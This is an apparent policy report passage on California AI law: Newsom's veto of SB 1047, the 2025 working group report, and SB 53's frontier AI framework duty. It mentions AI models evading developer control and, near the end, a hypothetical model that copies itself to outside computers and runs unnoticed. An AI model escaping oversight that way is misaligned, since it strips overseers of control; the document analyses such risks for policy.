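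Newsom wanted rules that could keep pace with the technology. SB 1047 provided for some of this through yearly state guidance and an adjustable compute threshold, but he discussed neither. He mentioned the Board of Frontier Models only to say that it would "oversee the development of these models", which overstated its role. The board's main job was to approve an agency's regulations and guidance.

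### What Newsom accepted and what he left out

Newsom agreed with much of Wiener's argument. He wrote that California should not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and that "safety protocols must be adopted". He also wanted proactive guardrails and severe, clear and enforceable consequences for "bad actors". He disagreed with those who said there was no problem to solve or that California should not regulate risks to national security. A "California-only approach" might well be justified, he wrote, especially if Congress did not act, but it had to be based on evidence and science.

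Newsom's concession about protocols is surprising because the bill he vetoed centred on a written safety protocol. He didn't explain what was wrong with SB 1047's version.

The words "reasonable care", "negligence" and "liability" do not appear in Newsom's veto message. He did not discuss the Attorney General's power to sue, the audits, or the state guidance that would have helped a court decide whether a developer had been careful. The only guidance he mentioned was the federal institute's. He also did not mention open-source models, although opponents had raised them in several letters asking for a veto.

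The sentence about bad actors in Newsom's veto message comes closest to addressing liability. "Bad actors" could mean terrorists who misuse a model or companies that cut corners, but the term fits poorly with a duty of care, which also applies to well-meaning companies. *California's AI Act Vetoed*, a column by the law professor Pamela Samuelson in Communications of the ACM, goes further than Newsom's message when it reports that he agreed AI firms should be accountable for harms to which they have contributed.

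### The campaign for a veto and for a signature

Newsom had a month to decide, and both sides lobbied him throughout. The bill's opponents wrote mostly about innovation and open-source software. A mid-September *Open Letter* warned of a "downstream chilling effect" on investment and small businesses. A coalition letter, R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges Governor Newsom To Consider Vetoing SB 1047*, blamed similar rules for Europe's weak technology sector and complained that CalCompute, a planned public computing cluster for researchers, had shrunk to a feasibility study. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce called the requirements premature and duplicative of federal work. Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, called for a veto in an AI-generated rock song, according to Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley*.

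Eight Californian Democrats in the US House of Representatives, led by Zoe Lofgren, wrote to Newsom on 15 August, before the legislature passed the bill. Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California’s AI bill* (2024) reports that they made the same objection as Lofgren's letter to Wiener, that safety methods were immature. They also thought the bill focused on extreme scenarios and neglected present harms such as deepfakes, and that nobody could expect developers to fully control what users did. Mark Surman, president of the open-source developer Mozilla, told Roll Call that a company could test its model properly and still be liable after someone else modified it.

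The bill's sponsors, Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action, claimed wide support for signing it. Their *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024) counts more than 4,000 calls to the governor's office in September, and support from over 70 academic researchers, more than 120 employees of frontier AI companies, and several large unions. The employees' argument was probably the most useful to Newsom, since they knew what compliance would involve. They told him the requirements were "feasible and appropriate", according to Transformer's *Gavin Newsom has caved to the billionaires*. More than 125 entertainers and producers asked him to stand up for the public against "a few Silicon Valley giants". Anthropic did not fully endorse the bill and still found some parts of it "concerning or ambiguous", according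 to West Hawaii Today's *Gavin Newsom vetoes California’s contentious AI safety bill* (2024).

The AI Policy Institute found strong support for the bill in its earlier surveys. It then worked with the policy writer Dean Ball, a critic of the bill, on more neutral wording, and still found 62% in favour and 25% against. thezvi, who reports the figures, accepts the objection that most voters had hardly thought about the subject.

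At Dreamforce, a conference run by the software company Salesforce, Newsom said on 17 September that he feared a "chilling effect" on AI development and didn't want California to lose its dominance of the industry, according to Bloomberg's *Newsom Says He’s Concerned About ‘Chilling Effect’ of AI Bill* (2024). The bill's chances on the betting site Polymarket fell from 46% to 20% that day. But Los Angeles Times' *Careful not to stifle innovation, Newsom hesitates on major tech bills* (2024) reports that he also spoke of a "deep sense of responsibility" to deal with the more extreme concerns. He told the newspaper that his decision on a bill like this one depended on how persuasive the last person on the phone had been.

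The same article reports that Facebook and Google together spent nearly $800,000 on lobbying in Sacramento in the first half of 2024. That sum covered dozens of policies besides SB 1047, so it is weak evidence of the scale of lobbying against the bill. Several technology executives and investors had each given more than $100,000 to Newsom's campaign against his 2021 recall. One of them was Ron Conway, who reportedly lobbied hard against SB 1047.

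### Whether Newsom rejected the duty of care

People often describe the veto as a rejection of legal responsibility for AI developers. Jacobin's *With Newsom’s Veto, Big Tech Beats Democracy* (2024) argues that AI companies especially dislike being liable for harm, that SB 1047 relied on liability, and that Newsom gave in to their pressure. Gluck's *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill* (2024) describes the bill as imposing "a form of liability," but none of the reasons it reports for Newsom's veto concerns liability.

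Newsom's written reasons don't directly support this reading. The "stringent standards" he complained about presumably included the duty of care, but he objected to applying them to harmless uses, not to the standards themselves. His demand for evidence supports the reading a little more. If science cannot yet show which precautions work, a court will struggle to decide whether a developer took enough of them, and Lofgren had made a similar argument. But Newsom didn't draw that conclusion, and the same doubt would apply to the safety protocols he said California must adopt.

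The lobbying offers better evidence that liability influenced the veto. Surman and the House Democrats both objected to making developers answer for what other people did with their models. Ball, who welcomed the veto in Hyperdimensional's *What Comes After SB 1047?*, wrote that liability was the only major part of the bill to receive significant public debate. Newsom was almost certainly aware of the issue. But the people who wrote to him also complained about open source, investment and duplication of federal work, and his remarks at Dreamforce were about California's lead in the industry. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, reports that observers saw the lobbying and the opposition from Congress as key factors in the decision. This pressure may explain why he vetoed the bill without making clear which clauses he disliked.

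Later explanations of the veto go further than the evidence. Transformer says that Newsom "caved" to billionaires because he wanted to run for president. In KQED's *California Blinks*, Thad Kousser, a political scientist at the University of California San Diego, offered the milder guess that officials who could not predict the bill's effects heard so many warnings from industry that a veto seemed safer. Both explanations are possible, but they don't depend on what Newsom thought of reasonable care.

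California's governor can veto individual items only in spending bills, so Newsom had to accept or reject SB 1047 as a whole. His veto kept a duty of care written for frontier models from becoming law, and the industry's dislike of liability probably contributed to that outcome. He did not reject the duty in writing. The veto also left ordinary negligence law unchanged, under which developers "already have to exercise reasonable care", as Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, noted.

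### Replies to the message

Wiener thought the objections contradicted one another. In his office's statement, *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, he summarised them as saying that the bill "doesn't go far enough, yet goes too far". He called any suggestion that it lacked an empirical basis "patently absurd", since leading AI researchers had helped to write it. He said his office would have welcomed the governor's criticisms while it could still change the bill, and he told KQED that Newsom's staff had not engaged with it during the bill's passage. This is a fair complaint about the scope threshold in particular, which the legislature could have amended at any point that summer.

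thezvi went through the message line by line and did not believe the part about small models. A bill that covered more companies would have been more likely to meet a veto, he argued, and Newsom had been worrying about a chilling effect less than two weeks earlier. Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, added to the confusion by thanking Newsom for enabling "small entrepreneurs and academia" to dominate AI. As Miles Brundage, another of the commentators thezvi quotes, observed, Newsom had just criticised the bill for leaving small models out.

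Ball was more willing to believe the governor, and expected him to regulate. He worried that the passage about high-risk settings might lead to rules for each separate use of AI, with businesses filing paperwork whenever they tried something new. thezvi shared that worry and added that such rules would do nothing about a dangerous model once it existed. Ball suggested breaking SB 1047 into smaller bills on audits, whistleblowers or transparency.

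Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark said the core of SB 1047 was making developers produce meaningful safety policies and "ensuring some way of checking they're following their own policies". His description leaves out the duty of reasonable care, which would have let the state challenge the policies themselves. So even Anthropic, which had cautiously favoured SB 1047, did not treat that duty as essential to the successor bill.

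OpenAI thanked Newsom and offered to work with the state on "deepfakes, child safety, and AI literacy", in a statement quoted by Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024). None of these was a subject of SB 1047. The California Chamber of Commerce also thanked him and asked that future laws use clear definitions and conform to national standards.

### The expert group

On the day of the veto, Newsom announced that three academics would help the state develop "workable guardrails". They were Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes, a dean at the University of California, Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and a former justice of the California Supreme Court. They were to focus on the trajectory analysis that he had found missing from SB 1047. Newsom also promised to return to the subject with the legislature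 in its next session.

He also signed SB 896, which requires the state's Office of Emergency Services to assess the threats that generative AI poses to critical infrastructure, including those that could cause mass casualties. The office was already working with frontier AI companies on risks to energy supplies, and Newsom told it to examine water next and then communications.

The choice of experts annoyed the bill's supporters. Li and Chayes had both opposed SB 1047, and Li had an AI start-up, World Labs, that had raised $230 million (Fortune, 2024). *Gavin Newsom and Silicon Valley quash AI safety effort*, a news report reposted by meetrajeshwar (2024), quotes Teri Olle of Economic Security California, one of the bill's sponsors, who found it "ironic" to have people who had spoken out against safeguards design them. Li replied that leaving out experts from universities and start-ups would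 be just as ironic, and that if her position was a conflict of interest, so was the influence of the big technology companies. Wiener said he looked forward to working with the group, which published its final report in June 2025 (California Governor's Office, 2025).

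## The Joint California Policy Working Group report

Newsom's experts took almost nine months to complete their report. In December 2024, the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models (2024) promised a draft, a round of public comment and a final report for the governor and legislature by the following summer. The group published the draft on 18 March 2025 and the final report on 17 June.

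Chayes, Cuéllar and Li led the work. Rishi Bommasani of Stanford and Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment were the lead writers, and eighteen other academics and policy researchers advised or helped write. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) takes no position "for or against any particular piece of legislation" (p. 3). It mentions SB 1047 only in passing and never assesses the bill's duty of reasonable care.

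The group received more than 60 comments on the draft, at least a quarter each from academics, businesses and non-profits. It then revised the draft throughout (pp. 43–44). It acknowledged that compulsory disclosure might conflict with the First Amendment, extended its discussion of whistleblowers to people who are not employees, paid more attention to models that companies use only in-house, and strengthened its criticism of laws that rely on computing power alone.

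According to the final report, evidence that models could help novices with weapons, or escape human control, had grown "even since the release of the draft" (p. 12). In April, OpenAI had reported that its models were "on the cusp" of being able to help novices create known biological threats. In May, Anthropic had put extra safeguards on Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed them. Both companies were describing how close their models had come to capability thresholds they had written themselves. The group used those thresholds to judge that risk was rising, without examining whether the companies had set them at the right level.

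### Evidence before harm

The Office of Governor Gavin Newsom's press release on the draft, *California strengthens its position as the global AI leader* (2025), presents the group's work as the "trajectory analysis" that Newsom had found missing from SB 1047. The group relied on the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, a review by 96 experts led by computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, instead of making its own forecast. It reported that experts disagree on whether progress will be slow, rapid or extremely rapid, with some evidence for each view (p. 11).

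From this the group thought that some of the evidence Newsom wanted before a law would arrive only because of one, which he had not anticipated in his veto message. Bengio's review describes an "evidence dilemma" in which rules based on thin evidence may turn out to be useless, but by the time the evidence is strong it may be too late to act (p. 10). The group's solution is to pass laws that produce evidence. The state would learn more about the risks from disclosure, access for outside researchers and incident reports, and could then decide whether it needed stricter rules.

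The group also accepted evidence other than a record of past harm, including simulations, adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) and comparisons with other industries. It pointed out that nobody needs to watch a nuclear weapon explode to know that it would cause extensive harm (p. 14). For its historical cases, the group looked at moments when regulation could have changed the outcome, using newspapers, journal articles and government documents from the time (p. 16).

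The group calls its approach "trust but verify". It says the state should draw on developers' expertise, since they know their own models best, but someone independent should be able to check their claims (p. 25). Anthropic welcomed the draft's emphasis on transparency as a "low-cost, high-impact" way to learn about a new technology.

### The tobacco case

The group bases its main argument for requiring disclosure early on the history of cigarettes (pp. 18–20). Studies linked smoking to lung cancer in the early 1950s, and in 1954 the American Cancer Society found a death rate 52% higher among smokers. The manufacturers' own research confirmed the danger, but they stressed uncertainty in public and funded research organisations that would call for further study. Federal regulation in 1966 required one line on each packet saying that smoking "may be hazardous to your health". South Dakota had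 considered a skull and crossbones, which the companies fought. The federal rules then overrode stronger efforts by the states (p. 15).

Lawsuits eventually exposed what the tobacco companies had known. In a 1998 settlement with 52 state and territory attorneys general, the four largest manufacturers agreed to pay an estimated $200 billion to $240 billion over the next 25 years.

The group reasons that a company that privately knows of a risk from a product it sells has a motive to keep the public in doubt. Regulators who see only the public debate then choose weak rules, and the courts correct the problem decades late. The group therefore argues that the state should require companies to share their research while it can still affect policy, even when "causal links to potential outcomes" are not yet definitive (p. 16). Frontier AI developers are in a similar position because they know more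 than anyone else about what their models can do.

Several commenters objected to the comparison with tobacco companies because AI companies already publish safety reports and invite outside testing, which tobacco companies did not do (p. 41). The group had said that it was not accusing AI companies of the same motives (p. 14). The tobacco companies were also hiding fairly solid findings, and independent scientists had already published the central one. AI developers often don't know how dangerous their models are, and the group itself describes current testing methods as "nascent and ad hoc" (p. 10). A disclosure law might therefore produce many uncertain test results, which would be worth having but would not settle much without people able to interpret them. The group partly concedes this when it writes that "transparency alone is insufficient" and calls for independent checks (p. 19).

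### What developers should disclose

The group named five subjects on which developers should be more open: how they acquire data, how they manage risk, how they protect model weights, how they test models before release, and what happens when people use the models (pp. 26–27). To show how little the public knew, it cited the 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores 14 major developers on openness. They averaged 47% on risks, 31% on what they were doing to reduce those risks, and 15% on their models' effects on society.

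The group thought most of this information should go to the public, because journalists, academics and campaigners are often the first to notice harm (p. 26). It expected the cost to be low, since companies already produce much of the material internally (p. 31). It also thought the industry was so secretive that companies could reveal a good deal more before running into real conflicts with security or trade secrets (p. 30).

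The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a civil liberties non-profit, supported all this but wanted more detail. Its *CA AI Working Group Draft Report Comments* (2025) warned of "transparency-washing", meaning token disclosures that require nothing of developers and hold nobody to account. CDT argued that a label such as "medium risk" is of little use to an outside scientist, so developers should publish enough about their tests for others to repeat them. It also wanted developers to explain how they decide that a model is safe enough to release. Such explanations are essential to capability thresholds, which are meaningful only if outsiders can see why the developer set them where it did.

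CDT also raised the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to make people or companies speak. In response, the final report says that courts are more likely to uphold a disclosure rule if the information is "purely factual and uncontroversial" (p. 31). A test score fits that description better than a company's explanation of which risks it considers tolerable, so the most useful disclosures may also be the easiest to challenge in court.

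### Outside checks and reports of harm

The group called independent risk assessment "essential" (p. 27). Developers' own staff and paid contractors are few, tend to come from similar backgrounds, and have commercial ties to the company. Thousands of outside researchers are willing to look for flaws, but companies often forbid this in their terms of service, and a researcher who finds a dangerous flaw risks a ban or a lawsuit. The group therefore favoured a legal safe harbour for research in the public interest, like the protection cybersecurity testers have (p. 28). More than 350 researchers and advocates had asked for such a safe harbour in March 2024.

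This would help people examine models that are already public. CDT had pointed out that the draft didn't address outside testing before release, when the results could still prevent harm. In the final text, the group asks developers to disclose how rigorous and independent any such tests were (p. 26), and suggests that states use federal institutes to run standardised evaluations (p. 28). But it doesn't recommend making developers give outsiders early access, and it doesn't call for compulsory yearly audits, which SB 1047 would have required. It mentions audit proposals in Illinois and New York without endorsing them (p. 9).

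The group found a gap in whistleblower protection that matters for any system based on company promises. Existing laws mostly protect people who report illegal acts. An employee who reveals that a company released a model "without following the protocol laid out" in its safety policy may have no protection, because breaking a voluntary policy is often legal (p. 29). The group suggested that lawmakers consider covering a broader range of good-faith reports, and perhaps contractors. *LawAI's Comments on the Draft Report* (Arnold, Bullock and colleagues, 2025), written by staff of the Institute for Law & AI, a legal research organisation, went further and said the law should protect anyone who discloses a risk to public safety, even if the company has broken no law or policy of its own. SB 1047 had contained a similar protection for employees.

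The group also proposed a government system for reporting "adverse events", a term from medicine for unexpected harm from a drug or vaccine (pp. 31–36). Developers would have to report such events, and users could choose to. The list of reportable events would start narrow, so that officials did not miss important reports among trivial ones, and would grow as they learned what to look for. Agencies with relevant expertise would see the reports and could often act under their existing powers.

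Reporting systems can be incomplete and expensive. The group cites evidence that many people fail to report adverse reactions to vaccines even when the law requires it, and an estimate that the federal scheme for cyber incidents will cost billions of dollars over ten years (p. 34). Reporting systems are also most useful for learning about harms that happen often. For rare catastrophes, they are valuable mainly if they capture near misses, so the definition of a reportable event matters a great deal. The group left that definition to lawmakers.

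### Scope thresholds and capability thresholds

The group defines a threshold as a rule that compares some quantity with a fixed value and gives "more regulatory scrutiny" to those above it (p. 36). This is a scope threshold. The group sorts such thresholds into four types according to what they measure (pp. 37–40):

| Measures | Example | The group's view |
|---|---|---|
| The developer | Number of employees | Generally undesirable, since small firms can build risky models and large firms may only be trying AI out |
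| The cost | Computing power used in training | Useful as a cheap first filter, but not alone |
| The model | Score on a test of finding software flaws | Promising, if people can agree on which tests to trust |
| The impact | Number of commercial users | Promising, but developers of open models may not know the number |

The third type measures what a model can do, as a capability threshold does, but crossing it would only bring the developer under a law. That law could require as little as a published report, without requiring safeguards or a halt.

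The group advised lawmakers to start from what they want a law to achieve and choose the measure that fits. For example, it thought a revenue threshold could make sense for shielding start-ups (p. 38), but it warned against ordinary measures of company size that ignore how the AI industry works (p. 39). SB 53 later combined revenue with computing power. The group's brief account of SB 1047 gives the bill's cost condition (p. 37) but leaves out its compute threshold.

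The measure that fits best can be impractical. A developer can estimate computing power before training but learns a model's test results only afterwards, so a law cannot easily use those results to impose duties on the training itself (p. 38). SB 1047's early exemption for models without hazardous capabilities had run into this problem. The group therefore proposed making thresholds adjustable, including the quantity they measure. Arnold and colleagues had given similar advice, calling computing power an "excellent initial filter" and capability tests a promising complement. They had also stressed that some competent body must update the thresholds.

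The group says very little about who should set capability thresholds. It notes that many companies have published frameworks with thresholds that trigger "concrete, safety-focused actions" (pp. 14–15). Later it suggests that these frameworks "may offer a pathway for industry consensus" on which risks to track and how to measure them, ideally with third-party auditors making the results comparable (p. 40). The group doesn't say whether developers should have the final word or whether a state agency should be able to overrule them. Some commenters raised "red lines", limits that no developer may cross, which the group lists among the matters it had not discussed (p. 42).

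However, the group warns about an earlier New York law on AI that let companies decide for themselves whether it applied to them. The group cites research indicating that the law may have failed because so many companies decided that it didn't (pp. 38–39), and uses this as a reason to choose scope thresholds that outsiders can verify. A developer that writes its own capability threshold, and alone judges whether its model has crossed it, has at least as much freedom to decide that it hasn't.

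### Liability and the duty of care

The term "duty of care" appears once in the body of the report, in a list of state laws that includes Colorado's act on automated decisions (p. 9). The group discusses lawsuits more often, mostly as something to avoid. It calls litigation "inherently reactive and piecemeal" (p. 16) and says that oversight falls to the courts when other rules are unclear (p. 17). Its example is Robert Tappan Morris, the student whose computer worm spread through the early internet in 1988. Morris was convicted of a crime, so his case is little evidence of whether the threat of a negligence claim makes companies more careful.

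Gabriel Weil and Mackenzie Arnold of the Institute for Law & AI thought the working group's "minimal discussion of liability" was a serious omission (Weil and Arnold 2025, *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*). They argued that liability suits a technology whose risks nobody can yet measure. A company that expects to pay for the harm it causes has a reason to find the best precautions itself, without waiting for regulators to agree on them. Courts also decide after the harm has happened, when they know far more. The group had suggested that insurance could push companies towards safety, but Weil and Arnold replied that a company with no prospect of being sued has no reason to buy it.

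Weil and Arnold also used another of the group's cases, the oil industry, to argue against it. Oil companies modelled global warming accurately for decades while telling the public that it was uncertain, and the group concluded that independent risk assessment could have improved the companies' incentives (p. 20). Weil and Arnold replied that the science of climate change has been public for a long time, and that emissions continued because burning fuel remained cheap for those who burned it. In their view, disclosure helps prepare for a measure that makes polluters pay, such as a carbon price, and liability would be that measure for AI.

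The group barely responded to Weil and Arnold's criticisms. The three draft sentences they had quoted and criticised, on insurance, the courts and oil companies, are unchanged in the final text (pp. 10, 17, 20), and the group's summary of the feedback does not mention liability. The group partly addressed their warning against giving developers immunity from lawsuits in exchange for transparency. It clarified that its safe harbour is for researchers (p. 28), but left open whether developers should have one too.

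Yet the group's argument for disclosure depends on liability more than the group acknowledged. Its members expected openness to benefit careful companies because published and verified safety practices would protect them in court, while those with "suspect safety practices would be most vulnerable to litigation" (p. 20). This works only if courts can still hold a careless developer responsible. The group therefore assumed that ordinary negligence law would continue to apply, and gave no reason to weaken it.

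The advantages Weil and Arnold list belong mainly to lawsuits after an injury, so they don't show that the two support SB 1047's version of the duty, which would also have allowed court action earlier. Liability after an injury works less well for catastrophes because a company cannot pay more than it owns, and Weil and Arnold point to separate work by Weil on risks too large to insure.

### Beyond disclosure

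The group clearly supported making developers publish their safety practices, and gave some support to making them follow those practices. It wanted incentives for companies to "create and follow through on stated safety practices", including those in their existing frameworks (p. 21). This is close to the duty that SB 53 imposes. But the group did not support the idea that such a duty is enough. It called transparency an "instrumental, rather than terminal, goal" (p. 25), and one of transparency's uses is to show whether the government needs to intervene further.

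The group's success stories, which concern pesticides, building codes and seat belts (pp. 22–23), also involve more than disclosure. In all three, government decided what was safe enough and made industry comply. Regulators assess a pesticide's toxicity and can fine those who misuse it. California's building code sets the maximum height of a stair. The federal government required seat belts in new cars from 1968, nine years after Volvo introduced the modern design. The group drew the moderate lesson that technology can thrive under well-designed rules, but readers who wanted SB 1047 back could have cited the same examples.

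The group's draft did not propose a law, so people with very different aims could welcome it. The news site CalMatters (2025) quotes praise from a technology trade association and from Koji Flynn-Do of the Secure AI Project, which had supported SB 1047. Daniel Kokotajlo, another supporter of that bill, called the draft progress but wanted it to specify what companies should do. Jonathan Mehta Stein of the California Initiative for Technology and Democracy thought it mainly advised the state to wait and see, and feared it would slow bills on harms already well documented. The AI Alliance, an association of technology companies and research institutions, had the opposite worry. Its *Feedback on the Draft Report by Joint California Policy Working Group* asked the group to explain why California needed new AI rules at all when existing laws could often suffice.

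Wiener told CalMatters in March that the draft struck "a thoughtful balance" and that his office was considering which recommendations to put into SB 53. The law includes much of the advice on disclosure, whistleblowers and incident reports, but a clause requiring independent audits was dropped.

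## SB 53: developers describe their own thresholds

Wiener introduced SB 53 on 7 January 2025, ten weeks before the Working Group published its draft report. The first version, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), only declared that the legislature intended to create safeguards for frontier models, perhaps using the group's findings. The bill contained nothing about safety frameworks or thresholds for its first six months.

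MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* describes the bill Wiener put forward in February as largely a whistleblower bill. By late March it had two parts, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). One protected people who reported "critical risks" from AI models, and the other created a consortium to plan CalCompute, the public computing cluster that had also been part of SB 1047.

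The Senate approved the bill by 37 votes to 0 on 28 May, according to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025). Later analyses list this vote on their first page, but the bill did not yet have a framework clause when the senators voted. The Assembly passed the bill on 12 September, by 45 to 7 according to the Senate's record. The bill returned to the Senate with a framework clause the next day and passed by 29 to 8, according to LegiScan.

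### The July draft

Wiener expanded the bill on 8 July, three weeks after the Working Group's final report. Encode AI (2025), which sponsored SB 53 with the Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action, praised the amendments as a "trust-but-verify" approach that drew on the Working Group's recommendations.

The new text covered any company that had trained a foundation model with more than 10^26 operations. Each would have to publish a safety and security protocol describing "in specific detail" how it tested for catastrophic risk, what safeguards it used and how it protected its model weights. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for a 16 July hearing, lists nine subjects the protocol would have to cover, and capability thresholds are not among them.

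The draft did have a separate definition of "dangerous capability". A model had one if it could do any of the following:

- give expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack or assist in one
- commit extortion, theft or a serious or violent felony with limited human intervention
- evade the control of its developer or user

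Catastrophic risk then meant a foreseeable and material risk of more than 100 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, involving one of these capabilities. The state had thus described the dangerous capabilities itself, as it had in the first draft of SB 1047. But SB 53 did not prohibit developers from training or releasing a model that had one of them.

### How thresholds entered the bill

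The committee added thresholds because developers were already using them. It quoted the model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, in which Google reported that the model had passed an "early warning alert threshold" and might reach a critical level for cyberattacks after a few more months of revisions. The committee took this passage and OpenAI's similar warning about biology from the Working Group's report. It concluded that a bill covering only testing procedures would miss how companies judged risk.

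Wiener agreed to amendments requiring a developer to publish its thresholds for dangerous capabilities and catastrophic risks, explain how it would tell whether a model had reached them, and state "the actions the large developer will take if each threshold is attained". The first time a model reached a threshold, the developer would have to report it to the Attorney General as a critical safety incident. When releasing a model, the developer would also have to publish a transparency report disclosing whether the model had reached any threshold and explaining why the evidence supported the developer's conclusions.

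The committee expected outside experts to check a developer's reports by testing its models against the developer's own thresholds. It did not suggest that the state should choose those thresholds. Outside testing works for a threshold such as a score on a public benchmark, but much less well for one as open to judgement as OpenAI's "meaningful help" to a novice.

The committee also added yearly independent audits, arguing that "a teacher would not allow students to grade their own exams" and expect complete honesty. But it accepted that there were too few qualified auditors and delayed the requirement until 2030. An auditor would have reported whether the developer had substantially complied with its protocol and identified any passages too unclear to assess for compliance, which would have discouraged vague promises.

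### The September amendments

Most of this did not survive the summer. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's second *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), written for a hearing on 11 September, lists the ways in which Wiener had narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns". The main changes were:

| Subject | After the July committee amendments | As amended by 5 September |
|---|---|---|
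| Revenue line | Over $100 million a year | Over $500 million a year, including affiliates |
| Models covered | All of a large developer's foundation models, unless its protocol explained why it left some out | Only models trained with more than 10^26 operations |
| Power over scope | The Attorney General could redefine "large developer" by regulation | The Department of Technology advises the legislature |
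| First time a model reaches a threshold | Developer reports it to the Attorney General | No separate report |
| Assessments of in-house use | Public | Confidential summaries to the Office of Emergency Services |
| Independent audits | Yearly from 2030 | None |
| Highest penalty | $10 million | $1 million |
| Whistleblower protection | Employees, contractors and some advisers | Employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents |

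The digests in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025) suggest that the version before the September text had already dropped the audit clause. The September text renamed the protocol a "frontier AI framework" and merged the definition of dangerous capability into that of catastrophic risk.

Many of the changes match a July letter from the California Chamber of Commerce and several technology trade associations, which called the required disclosures "far too specific". The groups argued that a developer should be free to replace a safeguard named in its protocol if a better one came along, and that a detailed account of a company's security would help attackers. Lawmakers removed the words "in specific detail" from the bill. The security argument is a good one for the protection of model weights, but it is weaker for thresholds, because an attacker learns little from the level at which a company plans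 to add safeguards unless the disclosure reveals the contents of a secret test.

The Chamber and its allies also objected to giving the Attorney General "unfettered or unchecked authority" over who had to comply, and the September text removed that power. They had also complained that the bill regulated developers by size and ignored small, dangerous models. The amendments instead raised the revenue threshold and excluded large companies' smaller models, which could include a capable model trained cheaply on a larger one's output. The Chamber repeated the complaint in September, quoting the Working Group's advice against thresholds based on company size. Newsom signed SB 53 even though he had made a similar criticism of SB 1047.

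The cut in the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million came with higher possible fines for minor violations. Under the July text, the $10 million maximum applied only to a second or later violation that was knowing and created a material risk of death, serious injury or catastrophe. The first such violation was capped at $1 million. An unknowing violation that endangered nobody carried a fine of at most $10,000, and the developer had 30 days to correct its first one without paying anything. The September text replaced these tiers with a fine of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, and removed the chance to correct a mistake. The Chamber, which had asked for at least 60 days to make corrections, complained that a company could now face a $1 million fine for a paperwork error.

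Nobody has publicly explained who negotiated the changes. San Francisco Public Press' *California's new AI safety law created the illusion of whistleblower protections* reports that Wiener said he could not recall the details of the late amendments, and that his spokesperson declined to name the people and organisations involved. The letters show what opponents asked for, but not which requests persuaded Wiener.

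Anthropic supported the September version. It praised the bill for using disclosure instead of the "prescriptive technical mandates" it disliked in SB 1047, and said the requirements would formalise what it and other leading developers already did. It argued that without a law, companies might cut back their safety and disclosure programmes to compete. The sponsors had also described the duties as minimal compared with existing voluntary practice. If they were right, SB 53 mattered mainly for stopping companies from quietly abandoning safety work they already did.

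Chamber of Progress, a trade group that had campaigned against SB 1047, argued in July that SB 53 demanded an "impractical level of detailed planning" for speculative misuse. That objection applied mainly to the detailed July protocol. The group was still listed as an opponent in September, but the committee warned that some groups might not have had time to reconsider because the amendments had appeared only the week before.

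The committee's descriptions of the bill changed too. In July it wrote that the protocol would ensure "a baseline standard of safety practices to protect the public", and in September that the framework would ensure "a baseline standard of transparency for their processes". In July it also said that the bill used "major provisions and recommendations" of the Working Group, while in September it said that the bill used some of them. The September wording more accurately describes the law that Newsom signed.

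### The framework clause

The central duty is in section 22757.12(a) of California's Business and Professions Code, which AGORA reproduces. A large frontier developer must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a frontier AI framework.

Writing and publishing are easy to check. Implementing a framework means putting its procedures into practice, for example by assigning someone to run the tests, and complying with it means keeping the promises it contains. The July draft required developers only to "write, implement" and publish a framework, so "comply with" was one of the few additions in September that made the bill firmer. Without it, a developer could have argued that it had implemented its framework by setting up the right committees, even if it ignored them when releasing a particular model.

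The framework must apply to the developer's frontier models and describe "how the large frontier developer approaches" ten matters:

1. incorporating national and international standards and industry best practices
2. defining and assessing capability thresholds
3. applying safeguards based on those assessments
4. reviewing the assessments and safeguards when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively in-house
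5. using third parties to assess risks and safeguards
6. revisiting and updating the framework
7. protecting unreleased model weights
8. identifying and responding to critical safety incidents
9. setting up internal governance to make sure the company follows these processes
10. assessing and managing catastrophic risk from in-house use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight

The verb "approaches" weakens every item on the list. For instance, a developer must describe how it approaches the use of outside standards, but the law does not require it to adopt any particular standard. But once the developer writes a specific commitment into its framework, it must comply with that commitment.

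The second item concerns "thresholds used by the large frontier developer", so they are the company's own. The thresholds, which may have several tiers, are used to identify and assess whether a model has "capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk". The word "could" is fairly demanding because it covers models that might create a serious risk, and a threshold that a model crosses only when disaster is likely would be a poor way to find them. But the law does not say how well a threshold must identify such models.

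Several other items depend on this one. The third expressly bases safeguards on the results of the threshold assessments. The fourth makes those assessments part of the decision to release a model. The fifth, on third parties, does not mention thresholds, but an outside assessor hired under the framework will often check whether a model has reached one. In the transparency report for each new model, the developer must summarise the risk assessments it made under its framework, their results, and how far outsiders took part.

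A badly chosen threshold can therefore undermine all of these steps even if the company carries them out faithfully. Suppose a developer decides to act on loss of control only when a model can copy itself to outside computers and run there unnoticed for a month. Its new model can do this for a week. The developer adds no safeguards, an outside assessor confirms that the model is below the threshold, and the managers who review the release see no threshold crossed. The company has complied with its framework, and its transparency report is accurate.

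### What the law fixes and what it leaves open

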